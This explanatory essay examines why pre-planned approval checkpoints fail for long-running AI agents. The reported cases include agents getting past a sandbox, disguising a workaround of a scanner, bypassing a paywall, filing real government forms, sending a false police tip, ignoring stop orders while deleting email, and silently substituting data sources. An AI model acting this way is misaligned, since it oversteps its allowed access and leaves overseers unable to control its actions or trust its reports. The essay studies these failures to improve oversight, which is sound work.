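# Why oversight checkpoints planned in advance fail for long-running autonomous AI agents

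## What is an oversight checkpoint, and what makes it meaningful?

An oversight checkpoint is a point at which a reviewer examines an AI agent's work and can approve it, change it or stop it. People set checkpoints when they give an agent a job that nobody intends to watch from start to finish, such as moving a company's data or building a batch of features for an app. If the agent needs approval to continue, the checkpoint is an approval gate. If someone decided before the task started when the checkpoint would occur or what would trigger it, it is a fixed checkpoint. Fixed checkpoints depend on a forecast of how the task will go, so they may no longer provide useful oversight if a long task goes differently.

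An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, with little or no human input between actions. Software called the harness gives the model the current state of the work, carries out the action the model picks and returns the result. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish the agent from the harness in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, because the same model finishes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, covers both users who approve steps as the agent works and approval rules that developers write into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start. The distinction between agent and harness also matters for oversight, because a rule in the prompt works only to the extent that the model follows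 it, whereas the harness can block a command even if the model ignores the rule.

A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and runs for hours or days. Chen and colleagues measure a task's horizon by the number of decisions or actions between start and completion, regardless of which system attempts it. The tasks that Liu (2026), in *AgencyBench*, drew from everyday AI use take on average 90 tool calls (single uses of a tool), a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and hours of running time. Length alone does not make a task long-horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. When someone debugs a complex system, however, each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone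 who knows what came before. A reviewer can check the maths problems separately and in any order, but a wrong turn at step 10 of the debugging affects every step after it.

The plan is the agent's account of the steps it intends to take. It relies on assumptions, many of them unwritten, such as that a tool works or that nobody else needs a certain folder. Divergence occurs when the agent departs from the approved plan or when conditions differ from what the plan assumed. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one task.

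### How long agents now work alone

"Task length" can mean either METR's time horizon or clock time, and people often confuse the two. To calculate the time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt each task, records how long they take, and fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, and METR warns readers not to interpret it as how long an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

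Time horizons have grown very fast. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours at the start of 2026, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By May, METR was marking every estimate above 16 hours as unreliable because it had too few long tasks. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the new frontier at about a human working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months.

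The growth rate is more certain than the one-week horizon. Most human times in the new collection are estimates. In ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis of METR's method, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual variation between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Five working days would become about two, or more than eleven.

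The figures are much lower for work that people actually delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in November the company reported that its agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, required an 80% success rate and got much shorter time horizons from the companies' internal data: about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, by Faisal's account. Estimates tied to METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Much of that gap probably comes from the tasks, since METR's established collection consists of self-contained problems that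 a program can score, and little office work is like that. The lower figures are more informative for oversight, because if an agent completes 46% of the tasks people give it, somebody has to notice the 54% it doesn't complete.

There is no comparable survey of clock time, only individual accounts. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time. In rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, a development team describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, though not necessarily without supervision. Anthropic's *Building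 always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Ordinary developers can therefore now run agents continuously for a night or a day, and some agents have no planned end.

### The kinds of checkpoint

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds models, identifies three common patterns of human oversight: approval before a consequential action, review of results afterward, and triggers that halt an agent that otherwise runs freely when a risk signal appears. Sorting checkpoints by what prompts the review gives a slightly finer division into five types.

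The earliest checkpoint is plan approval, in which the agent writes down what it intends to do and the reviewer accepts or amends the plan before work begins. Each feature in Blahunka's overnight run started this way, although the reviewer was itself an agent, a manager that wrote no code. One approval can cover hours of work, so it takes little of the reviewer's time but depends heavily on the plan's assumptions.

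At the other end of the scale, the harness holds a single command until a person approves it. Zhou and colleagues describe Claude Code as offering a range of modes, from full autonomy to approval of every tool call. AgencyBench tasks average 90 tool calls, so the strictest mode would require an average of 90 decisions per task. Firms can instead list the commands that need approval, in settings for a user, a project or the whole organisation.

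In a milestone review, the reviewer checks a finished piece of work before the next one begins. Blahunka's agents had to supply tests and a screen recording as proof for each feature. Two other agents then reviewed the change, and the manager merged it only after the first agent had fixed the problems they found.

A time or budget limit can also trigger a review. Harnesses commonly cap the number of steps, the cost or the running time. A cap alone just ends the run, but it becomes a checkpoint when a reviewer looks at the work before letting the agent resume. Because a cap doesn't depend on the plan, it still applies after the plan has failed, but it may also stop the agent in the middle of a delicate operation.

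Escalation on a condition means the agent, or a monitor watching it, passes a decision to a person when some condition holds. Zhou and colleagues list actions on sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold as typical conditions. Operators can also attach their own checks to events such as a file write.

| Kind of checkpoint | Fixed before the task starts | Open until the task runs |
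|---|---|---|
| Approval of a plan | The moment of review and what a plan must contain | The plan itself |
| Approval of single actions | The types of action that need a yes | How often they come up, and with what details |
| Milestone review | The milestones and, usually, the standard for passing them | When and by what route the agent gets there |
| Review after a set time or budget | The limit | What the agent is doing when it reaches the limit |
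| Escalation on a condition | The condition, and who or what checks for it | Whether the condition ever holds, and where |

All five have an entry in the middle column. Escalation still requires someone to think of the triggering condition in advance, though it looks the most flexible because nobody has to specify where it will happen. A confidence threshold won't catch an agent that is confidently wrong. The alternative is a redrawn checkpoint, which someone adds, moves or rewords during the task because the plan or the situation has changed. A person or program has to notice the change and see that it matters, and current models are weaker at judgement than at work with a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design evaluations for its own research, its staff found none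 of the evaluations useful.

### A weekend migration

In a hypothetical example, a firm wants to move its customer records to a new database over a weekend. On Friday evening an agent writes a plan: export the records from the old database with the firm's export tool, copy them into the new one, compare the two, and switch the old one off. The data manager, who will be at home, sets three checkpoints: one at the plan, one before the copying, and one before the agent switches off the old database. At the last checkpoint, the manager will see the row counts for the old and new records and will approve the shutdown if they match.

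The manager approves the plan on Friday and the copying on Saturday morning. An hour later the export tool fails, so the agent rebuilds the records from a backup made on Thursday night. To free disk space, it overwrites a shared backup folder in which two other departments keep their files. No gate covers this because the plan didn't involve that folder. On Sunday evening the agent reaches the last gate and presents two row counts, one from the backup and one from the new database. They match because the agent filled the database from that same backup. The manager approves the result, though both the backup and the database are missing the customers who signed up on Friday.

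### Four conditions

A checkpoint is meaningful when the reviewer's answer can still steer the task toward what the reviewer wants. That requires placement, relevance, judgement and validity.

Placement means the checkpoint comes before the choice that matters. The weekend migration had no checkpoint before the agent overwrote the shared folder, so a more careful manager would not have saved the two departments' files. A review after an action can still be well placed if the agent can undo the action or if the choice that matters comes later. For example, a review of a finished draft is well placed only if it happens before the draft goes out to customers.

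Relevance means that the reviewer faces the question that matters at the time of the review. Comparing row counts was a sensible check on Friday, when the two counts were going to come from different places and a mismatch would have exposed lost records. Once both counts came from the same backup, they would match even if records were missing. On Sunday, the reviewer needed to know whether the new database held everything in the old one. The agent could have counted the rows in the old database, which was still running.

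Judgement means that the reviewer has the information, time and attention to decide. The manager on Sunday had time and, we assume, attention, but saw two equal numbers and no mention of the failed export tool. Replacing the manager with an agent would not have helped if the agent saw the same two numbers. More information does not always help either, because a reviewer who receives the full log of a 14-hour run may not read it. OpenAI's researchers often run several agent sessions at once, so each session gets only part of one person's attention.

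Validity means that the agent does what the reviewer approved, in circumstances like those the reviewer had in mind. On Saturday morning the manager approved a copy of the live records, but the agent then copied records that were two days old. The checkpoint was in the right place, the question was the right one, and the manager answered it properly, yet the approval didn't cover what the agent did. Nobody could have seen this at the checkpoint because validity, unlike the other conditions, depends on what happens after the approval.

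A checkpoint has to meet all four conditions, because failing any one is enough to disconnect the reviewer's answer from the outcome. Each condition is a matter of degree. A copy that starts an hour late is plainly the copy the manager approved, while one from a different source plainly isn't. Many cases fall between these, and the word "like" in the last condition has to cover them. A reviewer can still make the wrong decision at a checkpoint that meets all four. A manager who knew about the backup might still have said yes, and the checkpoint would have been meaningful even though that decision was a mistake.

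Checkpoints that fail the test can still be useful. Having to write a plan may improve the agent's work even if the reviewer only skims it, and a row count would still catch a copy that stopped halfway. The danger is that the record they leave can look the same whether or not the work went wrong. After the invented weekend, the firm's log lists three gates and three approvals, exactly as it would if the export tool had worked.

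## How do long tasks leave the path their checkpoints assume?

Long tasks leave their expected path in at least four ways. A step may fail, leading the agent to substitute another. The agent may learn something that changes the task. Steps that are each acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would approve. The agent may also lose an instruction from early in the task, sometimes the one telling it to ask before acting. As a result, a planned checkpoint may come at the wrong point in the task or check something that no longer matters.

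### A failed step and its substitute

A model trained to finish tasks will often respond to an error by looking for another way to finish. The weekend migration went wrong this way when the export tool broke and the agent turned to a backup. The data manager had placed the checkpoints by reading the plan for risky steps, and the plan didn't include the backup. So no checkpoint covered the new action, and a later checkpoint may also become irrelevant if its question was written for the original step.

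Weaker agents strayed from the expected path less because they gave up when blocked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models that ran into a restriction "would simply stop and return to the user", but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour getting past the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then posted its results on GitHub.

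Even a well-placed sandbox does not serve as a checkpoint if it blocks an action without passing the decision to a person. A persistent model can treat the refusal as one more obstacle. Review after the fact also came too late. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

The same account includes two smaller cases, from tests in which OpenAI replayed earlier situations with new safeguards in place. In one, after a computing resource disappeared, the model logged into other machines belonging to its user and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into other employees' machines. In the other, every command was hanging, so the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which timed out. OpenAI rated both cases low in severity, probably correctly, but it is hard to imagine anyone planning a checkpoint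 for either in advance.

Substitution can also move an agent from a practice setting into a real one. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice environments failed to load. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August, and adds that none had been processed when they were discovered. The detail about the practice environments comes from a brief news item and deserves some caution. If it is right, a checkpoint inside the practice environment would not have stopped the applications, because the agents were no longer working there.

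Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts such behaviour by Claude into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting past a restriction on data, and getting around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a case in which Claude accessed aggregate vote counts that normally cost a fee, without any person's authorisation.

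Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed over the summer. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The report gives only examples, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents do this, and it doesn't test approval gates. It is better evidence of what agents do when the obvious route is blocked, since two of the four categories are workarounds of that kind.

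### New information

Suppose the export tool in the migration works, but while copying the records the agent finds several thousand with a note saying that the customer has asked the firm to delete them. Nothing has failed, and the agent can still follow the plan exactly. On Sunday the manager compares the two row counts, which match only because the agent has copied records the firm had promised to erase. The checkpoint comes early enough, before the old database is removed, but comparing row counts is no longer the relevant check, because the manager chose it before anyone knew about the deletion requests.

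Claude models ran into a more serious version of this problem in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The people who planned the task made the false assumption, and the agents could have discovered that it was false. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret the evidence that it was on the real internet.

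That finding weakens the case for relying on an escalation rule. "Stop and ask if this turns out not to be a simulation" is a sensible rule, but it works only if the agent reads the evidence correctly, and the failure here was that the agent misread it. A separate monitor might do better.

Incidents this bad seem to be rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. But the search concerned only one false assumption, so it gives little evidence of how often agents overlook routine new information, such as a note on a customer record.

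An agent can go wrong in this way even while following its instructions. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them, submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police. In the message, it claimed to remember someone in the area who matched the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Whoever wrote the instruction presumably assumed that a made-up entry on a random page would do no harm, but the content of this page showed that it could. A checkpoint set to catch departures from the instruction would have missed this, because filling in the form arguably followed the instruction.

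### Acceptable steps, unacceptable sum

An agent equipping a new office might need approval for every purchase. It requests thirty useful items at $400 each, and the office manager approves each one. The total is $12,000, which the manager would never have agreed to. The checkpoints are perfectly placed, with one before every purchase, but they are not relevant to the problem because the manager only ever judges whether a single item is reasonable, not whether the total is.

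A running total would solve the problem for money, but other effects of an agent's actions are harder to total. An agent might get permission to read a customer list, then to save a working copy in a project folder, then to share that folder with a supplier. Each request is routine, but granting all three gives the supplier the customer list. To catch this, whoever reviews the last request has to know what the agent saved in the folder earlier.

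OpenAI reached a similar view from experience. Many safety controls check single actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI argues that when actions unfold over hours, days or weeks, checking them one by one no longer reveals what the whole trajectory is working toward. In its example, a model had to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had already submitted successful, private solutions. The model tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's own server, and when an automated scanner blocked the attempt, it disguised what it was doing and carried on. OpenAI concluded that a long-running model can learn what an approval system fails to catch. The company paused internal access and added safeguards, including a monitor that reads the entire trajectory.

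The argument is sound because someone who sees one action at a time doesn't have the information to judge a sequence. But the scanner example is not the best support for it. The model told the user in its comments that it was taking these steps to get around the scanner, and a person who read that would probably have refused to allow the step without seeing the rest of the trajectory. So the case mostly shows an automated check missing something a human reader would have caught. The purchases and the shared folder, though invented, are clearer examples of steps that are harmless individually but harmful together.

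### Lost instructions

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a long task, the window fills with commands, outputs, error messages and file contents, and the original instructions become a small and distant part of it. These instructions may lose their influence even while they remain in the window. When the window is nearly full, many harnesses also replace the older text with a summary (compaction), which can leave an instruction out.

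Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described such a loss in February 2026 posts reproduced by Willison (2026). Yue had asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from her email inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small practice inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk, ignored her orders to stop, and continued until she ran to the computer hosting it. Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

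The explanation is plausible, but it is Yue's own, and she had doubts about part of the story. Another user suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had deleted all of those she could find and might have missed something. Either way, her approval gate was one sentence in the conversation. If that sentence disappears, placement fails for every remaining action at once. The practice inbox was too small to reveal this weakness, so her successful trial there told her little about how the agent would handle a longer task.

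A subtler problem is that a model can neglect an instruction that is still in its context. The best evidence for this is a brief remark by OpenAI, which found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training for better recall produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures. A gate in the harness, such as a mail tool that deletes nothing without the user's confirmation, works even if the instruction is missing or neglected.

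### How closely agents follow plans

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely coding agents follow a plan. They gave agents real software bugs to fix and a standard plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. They also tried eight variations, including no plan, the standard plan repeated every five steps, and plans with a phase removed, added or moved. Four models worked on 497 bugs from one benchmark and 31 from a harder one. Including extra runs of the standard plan to check for chance variation, the study produced 21,120 trajectories.

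Their compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions: the share of planned phases that the agent carries out, the share that first occur in the right order, and a fraction that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits has done two of the four planned phases, in order, and added none. Its fractions are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so its score is about 0.63.

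No model followed the plan exactly. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 added almost none but often skipped phases or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easy bugs and stayed closer to the plan on hard ones. Compliance was 13% lower on average on the harder benchmark, although 31 bugs is a small sample.

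The periodic reminders tested whether agents drift because they lose track of the plan. All four models fixed more bugs with reminders, but the compliance score rose clearly for only one, DeepSeek-V3. Reminders therefore seem to keep agents working on the task, but it is less clear that they make agents follow the plan.

These models are small or old by current standards, and fixing a bug is a short task compared with an overnight run. The plan was also a generic recipe in the system prompt that no user had read and approved. Agents might follow a plan more closely if they had written it themselves and a person had accepted it. Still, the experiment shows that agents often depart from a plan when nothing in the harness enforces it.

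Users also complain about agents departing from the expected course. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 4,367 posts that described an agent mishandling delegated work. Those posts described 6,623 separate failures. In 763 of them (11.5%), the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved.

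Agents abandoned the plan in 11.5% of reported failures, not 11.5% of all tasks, since people rarely post about tasks that went to plan. The reports are also an unreliable guide to which failures are most common. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of the failures and asked which ones they had encountered. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the one from Reddit (0.03).

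Several other categories in the same collection correspond to the routes above. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the reported failures, worked outside the scope of the task in 7.5%, and took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%. In only 0.5%, or 35 cases, did an agent keep following an outdated plan. That last figure may be low because these failures are harder to see than departures from the plan, since every step in the log looks correct. The 73 users expected the more severe failures, including consequential actions taken without asking, to be harder to notice.

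### Will better models keep to their plans?

Some evidence suggests that these problems come from the immaturity of current models and that better ones will follow the plan. Over the 18 months that Mittal and colleagues covered, failures to follow instructions, plans and expected procedures fell from 31.43% of reported failures to 20.65%. OpenAI improved its model's memory for instructions through training. Lost instructions will probably become less common, and harnesses can protect the important ones in the meantime.

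However, the falling percentage is a share of complaints, so it can shrink when people complain more about other things. Complaints about agents that waste resources or stop at the wrong time rose over the same period. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, users gave them larger and more complex tasks. Larger tasks have more steps that can fail and more time for the situation to change. OpenAI's experience also suggests that greater capability can bring risks. Its older models stayed in the sandbox because they weren't persistent enough to find a way out.

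Making an agent follow its plan exactly would leave much of the problem unsolved. The agent could still copy records marked for deletion, and a manager could still approve thirty purchases that were all on the shopping list. The agent would no longer make unapproved substitutions, because it would stop at the first broken tool. Stopping would have been better than what happened in the migration, but few people would leave an agent alone for a weekend if any error could end the job.

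Some departures from the plan also improve the work. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, the four models between them fixed 96 bugs that they had failed to fix with it, and 31 of those results held up across repeated runs. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had told the model to write a test reproducing the bug. The model wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the code to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and patched the bug correctly, although it may have seen the answer in training. Every model still fixed fewer bugs overall without a plan. But two of the models also regularly ran the project's existing tests, a useful step that the plan hadn't asked for. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial".

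It makes more sense to stop an agent based on what its departure from the plan affects, such as other people's files, a public website or something the agent can't undo, than to stop it at every departure. By that standard, the agent in the migration was free to try the backup when the export tool failed, provided it told the manager before asking for approval on Sunday, but it should have stopped before it touched the shared folder. If every departure triggered a stop, an extra test run would be handled the same way as an overwritten folder. People who tire of the interruptions might then demand strict compliance, and get an agent that keeps patching code to fit a faulty test.

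## What does an approval cover, and how long does it stay valid?

An approval can fail even when the reviewer judged well. The agent may do something the reviewer never approved, which is a failure of scope, or it may do what the reviewer approved after the facts behind the decision have changed, which makes the approval stale. The weekend migration failed on scope, because the manager approved copying the live records and the agent copied a backup. As an example of a stale approval, suppose the manager agrees at noon on Sunday to switch off the old database because nobody is using it. At two o'clock a sales team starts entering orders there, and at four the agent switches it off, relying on the noon approval.

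Comparing the agent's action with the wording of the approval would expose the copied backup but not the Sunday shutdown, which matches the wording. To catch the shutdown, a person or program would have to check again, shortly before four, whether anyone was using the database.

Both failures occur in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. For instance, OpenClaw could run a command with arguments it hadn't shown the user. In the other five, something changed after the approval and the product still treated the approval as valid, as when OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after it was approved. These counts don't show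 which failure is more common, because the selection rules excluded several kinds of flaw and an advisory exists only if someone noticed the problem.

### Goals, plans and commands

Suppose that on Friday the manager had approved only the goal of getting the customer records into the new database by Monday. When the export tool fails, the agent can reasonably try Thursday's backup, because the manager left the method open. But nothing in the approval rules out overwriting the shared folder to meet the goal, which the manager would never have agreed to.

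Approving the plan permits less. The plan includes the export tool, so the agent may run the tool again but must ask the manager before changing the source. If the manager approved only a single command, such as one run of the export tool with particular settings, the agent isn't even allowed to retry with different settings.

A broad approval therefore still applies when the work departs from the plan, but the agent has to guess its limits. A narrow one has clear limits but is little use after the first surprise. The manager could get some of both benefits, without having to predict which tool would break, by leaving the method open and limiting the effects. For example, the agent might be allowed to use any source that includes Friday's customers, but to write only to the new database and its own working folder.

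Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that different routes to a goal can involve different resources and services, so permission for one route does not necessarily cover another. They also describe how an approval can lose its limits before it reaches the software that enforces it. In their example, a user allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service can therefore accept the credential as valid and deliver the summary to Bob.

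*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking authorization at each tool call. Each action must fall within what a person delegated, even if the agent holds a valid credential. Software can do most of these checks, so narrow limits don't require a person to approve every call.

### Time of check to time of use

Computer security has long dealt with checks that go out of date. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a resource before using it, but the resource's state can change in between and invalidate the check. In one of its examples, a program with full administrator rights edits files for ordinary users. It checks that the user may write to a named file, then opens the file by that name. Between the two steps,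 an attacker replaces the file with a link to one the user may not write to, and the program opens the linked file with its administrator rights. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes this class of flaw as one where the object a name refers to changes between one use of the name and the next.

Programmers can lock the file before checking it, combine the check and the use in one operation, or at least shorten the gap between the check and the use. MITRE's most basic advice is to skip the check beforehand. Skipping it doesn't make the operation safe, but it limits the false sense of security. A stale approval creates the same false sense of security, since the log shows that someone did approve the action.

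Language-model agents widen the gap because the model takes time to reason between reading information and acting on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) published the first study of the problem in such agents. They judged by hand that 56 of 66 office and banking tasks from an existing benchmark were potentially exposed, because a later tool call relied on something an earlier one had read. Fusing two such calls into a single operation cut the gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Rewriting the users' prompts reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector caught at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences. With all the defences together, the share of executed trajectories containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

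An agent can't freeze a web page while it thinks, so the page may change before the agent acts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe an advertisement that loads over the spot an agent has decided to click. A price can also rise past the user's limit after the agent has read it, while the purchase button stays where it was. They found such vulnerabilities widespread among ten open-source browser agents. Their remedy monitors the page while the agent plans, then cancels the action if a relevant part has changed. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting on it from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

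Research on this problem is recent, and there is little of it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, lists only these two papers in its category for the problem. Both deal with gaps of seconds, but a person may take hours to answer a request.

### Approvals that wait for a person

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) examines what can happen during that wait. A team with a daily limit of 10 credits has spent 9. One agent asks to spend another credit, and the request goes to a manager. While the manager is deciding, a second agent spends the last credit. The manager then approves the first request, which was within budget when the agent made it but would now bring the team's spending to 11.

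The system can recheck the budget when the manager answers, or it can reserve the credit while the manager decides. Rechecking prevents the overspending but can invalidate the manager's approval. In Peng and Wu's test with competing requests, rechecking invalidated every pending approval and reserving preserved every one. But reserving held up more unrelated work when the system was busy. With 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second approval window, against 18.0% with rechecking. The test was a scripted simulation built to produce conflicts, with no language model and no real manager, so real approvals would lapse less often. Reserving also works only for things a system can hold. The firm could lock the old database against new orders on Sunday afternoon, but it can't stop a customer from withdrawing consent.

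Sometimes the person who gave the approval takes it back. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without valid authority.

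| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column overstates the models' carelessness, since agents that weren't told about a change sometimes had no way to discover it. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through tools the agents already had, and Sonnet still completed 9 of those 14 tasks without authority, while GPT completed 8. The three stronger models almost always respected a change they were told about. Only GPT regularly checked for changes itself, looking up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Newer models may check more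 often, but it is much safer for the system to tell the agent when an approval is withdrawn.

It is safer still if the service carrying out the action checks the approval at the moment the effect becomes permanent. Santos-Grueiro built such a check and found that it added less than a millisecond on average. The check has to confirm that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose approval 3 is still in force but covers version 7 of a support ticket, which is now at version 8. Approval 4 covers version 8, but its owner has withdrawn it. A program that looks separately for an approval in force and an approval for the current version will find both, even though no approval in force covers the current version.

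Such a check covers only the facts someone has listed. To stop the Sunday shutdown, the manager would have had to record "nobody is using the database" as a condition of the approval. Recording that condition is easier than predicting the sales team's plans, because it was the manager's reason for approving the shutdown.

An approval can also depend on evidence that the agent is competent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers a trading agent whose tests assumed ordinary market conditions. An order is approved under version 41 of the agent's authority and waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The system refuses the queued order, even though nobody has edited a policy. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading.

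### How fast approvals expire

A check at the last moment isn't always possible, so it would help to know how long an approval is likely to stay valid. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured this in simulations of five self-adaptive systems, which monitor themselves and adjust their own settings. A controller proposes an adjustment, and a language model can serve as the guardrail that approves or rejects it. The system keeps changing during the check, so an adjustment that was acceptable when checked may be unacceptable when it takes effect.

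The researchers replayed recorded runs. They took an action that the controller had proposed at one step and judged it again, unchanged, in the conditions recorded some steps later (eight in the main comparison). A fixed program that used no language model made both judgements by comparing the system's state with a set limit. The replay didn't simulate what would have happened if the action had been taken late.

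The verdict changed for 5.3% to 48.4% of proposed actions, depending on the system. These percentages include rejected actions that became acceptable as well as acceptable ones that became unacceptable, so they are not the share of approvals that expired. The rate did not always rise as verdicts aged. In two systems it was near 48% after one step and hardly changed afterwards, while in a third it rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight.

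The researchers measured expired approvals separately. Among the actions that were acceptable when checked and that the system let through, they counted how many had become unacceptable eight steps later. They compared runs with and without a rule that limits how long each approval lasts.

| Simulated system | Expired without the rule | Expired with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT, a wireless network of small devices | 24.0% | 0.0% |
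| SimTune, which tunes a simulator of cloud computing | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| mRUBiS, an online marketplace that repairs itself | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Switch, which changes between image-recognition models | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Simdex, which assigns jobs to servers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

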